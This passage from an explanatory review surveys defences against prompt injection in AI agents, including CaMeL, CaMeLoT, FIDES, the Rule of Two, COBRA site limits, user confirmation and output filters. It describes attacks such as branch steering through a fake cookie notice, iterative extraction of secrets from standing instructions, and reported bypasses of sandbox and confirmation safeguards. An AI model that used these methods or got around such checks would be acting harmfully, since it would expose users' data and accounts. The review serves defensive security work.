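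CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't know whether a cookie notice or a login page will appear, so its plan has to cover both. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. Their version kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

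It was also open to an attack called branch steering, in which the attacker deceives the model that examines the screen so that the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's site. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the attack leaves the plan unchanged. A rule about data is also hard to write here. Code can check an action like "send this document to this person" because its meaning is clear, but a click at some point on the screen could do anything.

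Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, address a different limit, which is that CaMeL's rules judge one action at a time, at the moment it is about to happen. Such rules can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as "close every incident ticket you open". CaMeLoT checks the finished plan before any tool runs. For a security team, it might enforce

Always (isolated(computer) ⇒ approved(computer)),

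meaning that at every point in every possible run, the agent has cut a computer off from the network only if someone approved it. If the plan could break the rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner an example of how, and the planner tries again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### FIDES and the Rule of Two

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks data but lets the planner work step by step. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the software combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. It is untrusted if any part of it is, and its permitted readers are the people allowed to read every part:

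readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B).

If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, then a summary of both can go only to Ben.

Once the planner has received untrusted text, the rules block any consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address. That alone would make the agent nearly useless, so FIDES stores untrusted text where the planner can't read it. To check whether an email contains a meeting request, the planner can query a quarantined model that answers only yes or no. An injection could make the answer wrong, but a one-word answer can't carry new instructions to the planner.

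On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was a real injection. FIDES with its rules on completed 41 to 59 percent of ordinary tasks, depending on the task group, while the unprotected agent completed 70 to 99 percent.

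Meta's Rule of Two, the working rule based on the lethal trifecta, requires no tracking. Willison (2025) covered it that November in his series of posts, *Prompt injection*. Its third property is broader than the trifecta's because it covers changing things as well as sending data out. An assistant that summarises an inbox but can't send anything would comply, while one that answers emails would need human supervision.

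The rule is easy to apply when designing a product, and a developer can enforce it with ordinary permissions. But it is too coarse to identify which of the answering assistant's hundred emails need a person's attention, and, as Fogel warned, two properties can be enough to cause harm.

A paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere also makes the more general point that an agent has to lose some freedom. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the paper's designs deliberately keep agents from performing arbitrary tasks.

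### Site limits and user confirmation

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a design that gives a browser agent a list of sites on which it may act. Nothing on a web page can add to the list, and each branch of the agent's plan has its own permitted destinations and tools. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice might still fool the model, but the software could block the agent from following it to a site that isn't permitted for that branch.

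The list has the same weaknesses as other allowlists. Strangers may be able to post or collect data on a permitted site, and a fixed list works better for paying an electricity bill than for comparing holiday cottages, which may require visiting sites that aren't on the list.

User confirmation can fill such gaps, because users know what they wanted. In principle, it could also allow many of the tasks that strict rules block. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system similar to CaMeL, which completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks with its rules off and 8 with them on. Its developers suggest asking the user when the rules block a task. But if each of the seven lost tasks led to one question, the user would have to answer a question in a third of all tasks, although hardly any of those tasks would involve an attack.

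Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", where users who are asked to approve too many actions stop checking them, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge the same problem with CaMeL. Expertise doesn't reliably protect users either. Willison points out that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged. Confirmation also fails if an attack bypasses the confirmation prompt, as when Zenity took over accounts through Claude for Chrome in the mode that is supposed to ask before acting.

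If a task depends on a critical detail that only untrusted content could supply, such as an address, COBRA asks the user for it while still making the plan, before any hostile page has had a chance to influence the question. Providing an address also takes at least brief thought, whereas a tired user can approve one without looking at it.

### Guarding a secret and judging an action

The most striking result in favour of ordinary code comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's standing instructions. An attacking model sent the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

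After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly strong. With more time, each defence that worked alone and had no output filter leaked the secrets:

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Scanning the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's messages as data | 84 |
| Ranking the standing instructions above the user's | 247 |
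| Stating the security rules at the start and end | 277 |

Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That figure may refer to each configuration, since their six test runs of 5,000 attacks each would add up to 30,000. With all the other defences combined but no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked minor fragments.

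The finding of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring both checked only for exact matches. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The result therefore mainly shows that the filter's code worked as designed. The attacker also typed its messages directly to the chatbot instead of planting them in outside content. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

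The filter still has an advantage because its task is small. It compares a reply with a short list of known text, regardless of why the model produced the reply. Nobody can write a similar list of everything private in an inbox, or of every action a user would regret. An email that sends tax records to a new accountant may be theft or exactly what the user asked for. The two emails could look identical, and the code has no access to the user's intent.

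Leong found the same boundary with deleted files. A monitor outside the model checked each attempted deletion against the folder the agent had permission to change. In 1,350 trials, no file outside that folder was deleted, despite 83 attempts. But when an agent with valid permission passed on a harmful request, files inside the folder were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor could check where a file was, but not whether anyone wanted to keep it. Leong describes the 1,350 trials as a test that the code was correct, not a measure of resistance to determined attackers, and 750 of them ended before the model received anything.

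If a product can avoid giving the model a secret, that protects the secret better than any filter. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords in separate software that the model can call, because an injection can't extract something the model never had.

### The four families compared

| Family | What it guarantees | What an attacker must find | Evidence of durability | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
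| Restrictions on outside content and links | The assistant can't use the specific content or links that the rule forbids | A permitted site that passes data on, another route out or a feature the rule doesn't cover | Mixed: from less than a day to many months; ChatGPT's rule on public addresses has no confirmed bypass since December 2025 | Usually low, but some harmless links fail or cause warnings |
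| Detectors and warning prompts | Nothing | Wording that the detector misses or the model obeys | Poor: automated search succeeded 71 to 99% of the time in tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low for warning prompts, high for the strictest detectors |
| Trained resistance | Nothing | An attack unlike those in training, or enough attempts | Improving with each model, but new kinds of attack still succeed | Low |
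| Limits enforced outside the model | The assistant can't take actions or move data in ways the rules forbid, if the code is correct | A harm the rules permit, data the code doesn't track, a programming mistake or a tired user | Strong in tests of CaMeL and FIDES; short and mixed in live products | Very low for one narrow block; CaMeL lost about a third to three-fifths of tasks |

The evidence in the last row comes from both research software and live products. The research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, have the best test results, but they have no release date from which to measure their durability. The limits in live products are much narrower. Comet's file block has held since February 2026, while researchers got around the network block on Copilot's code sandbox and the outgoing limits of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

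Both failures were gaps in ordinary software, which the vendor could close without anticipating every possible wording of an attack. Leong's monitor had a similar flaw. A set of 473 attacks revealed only one way past it, a coding mistake that Leong corrected.
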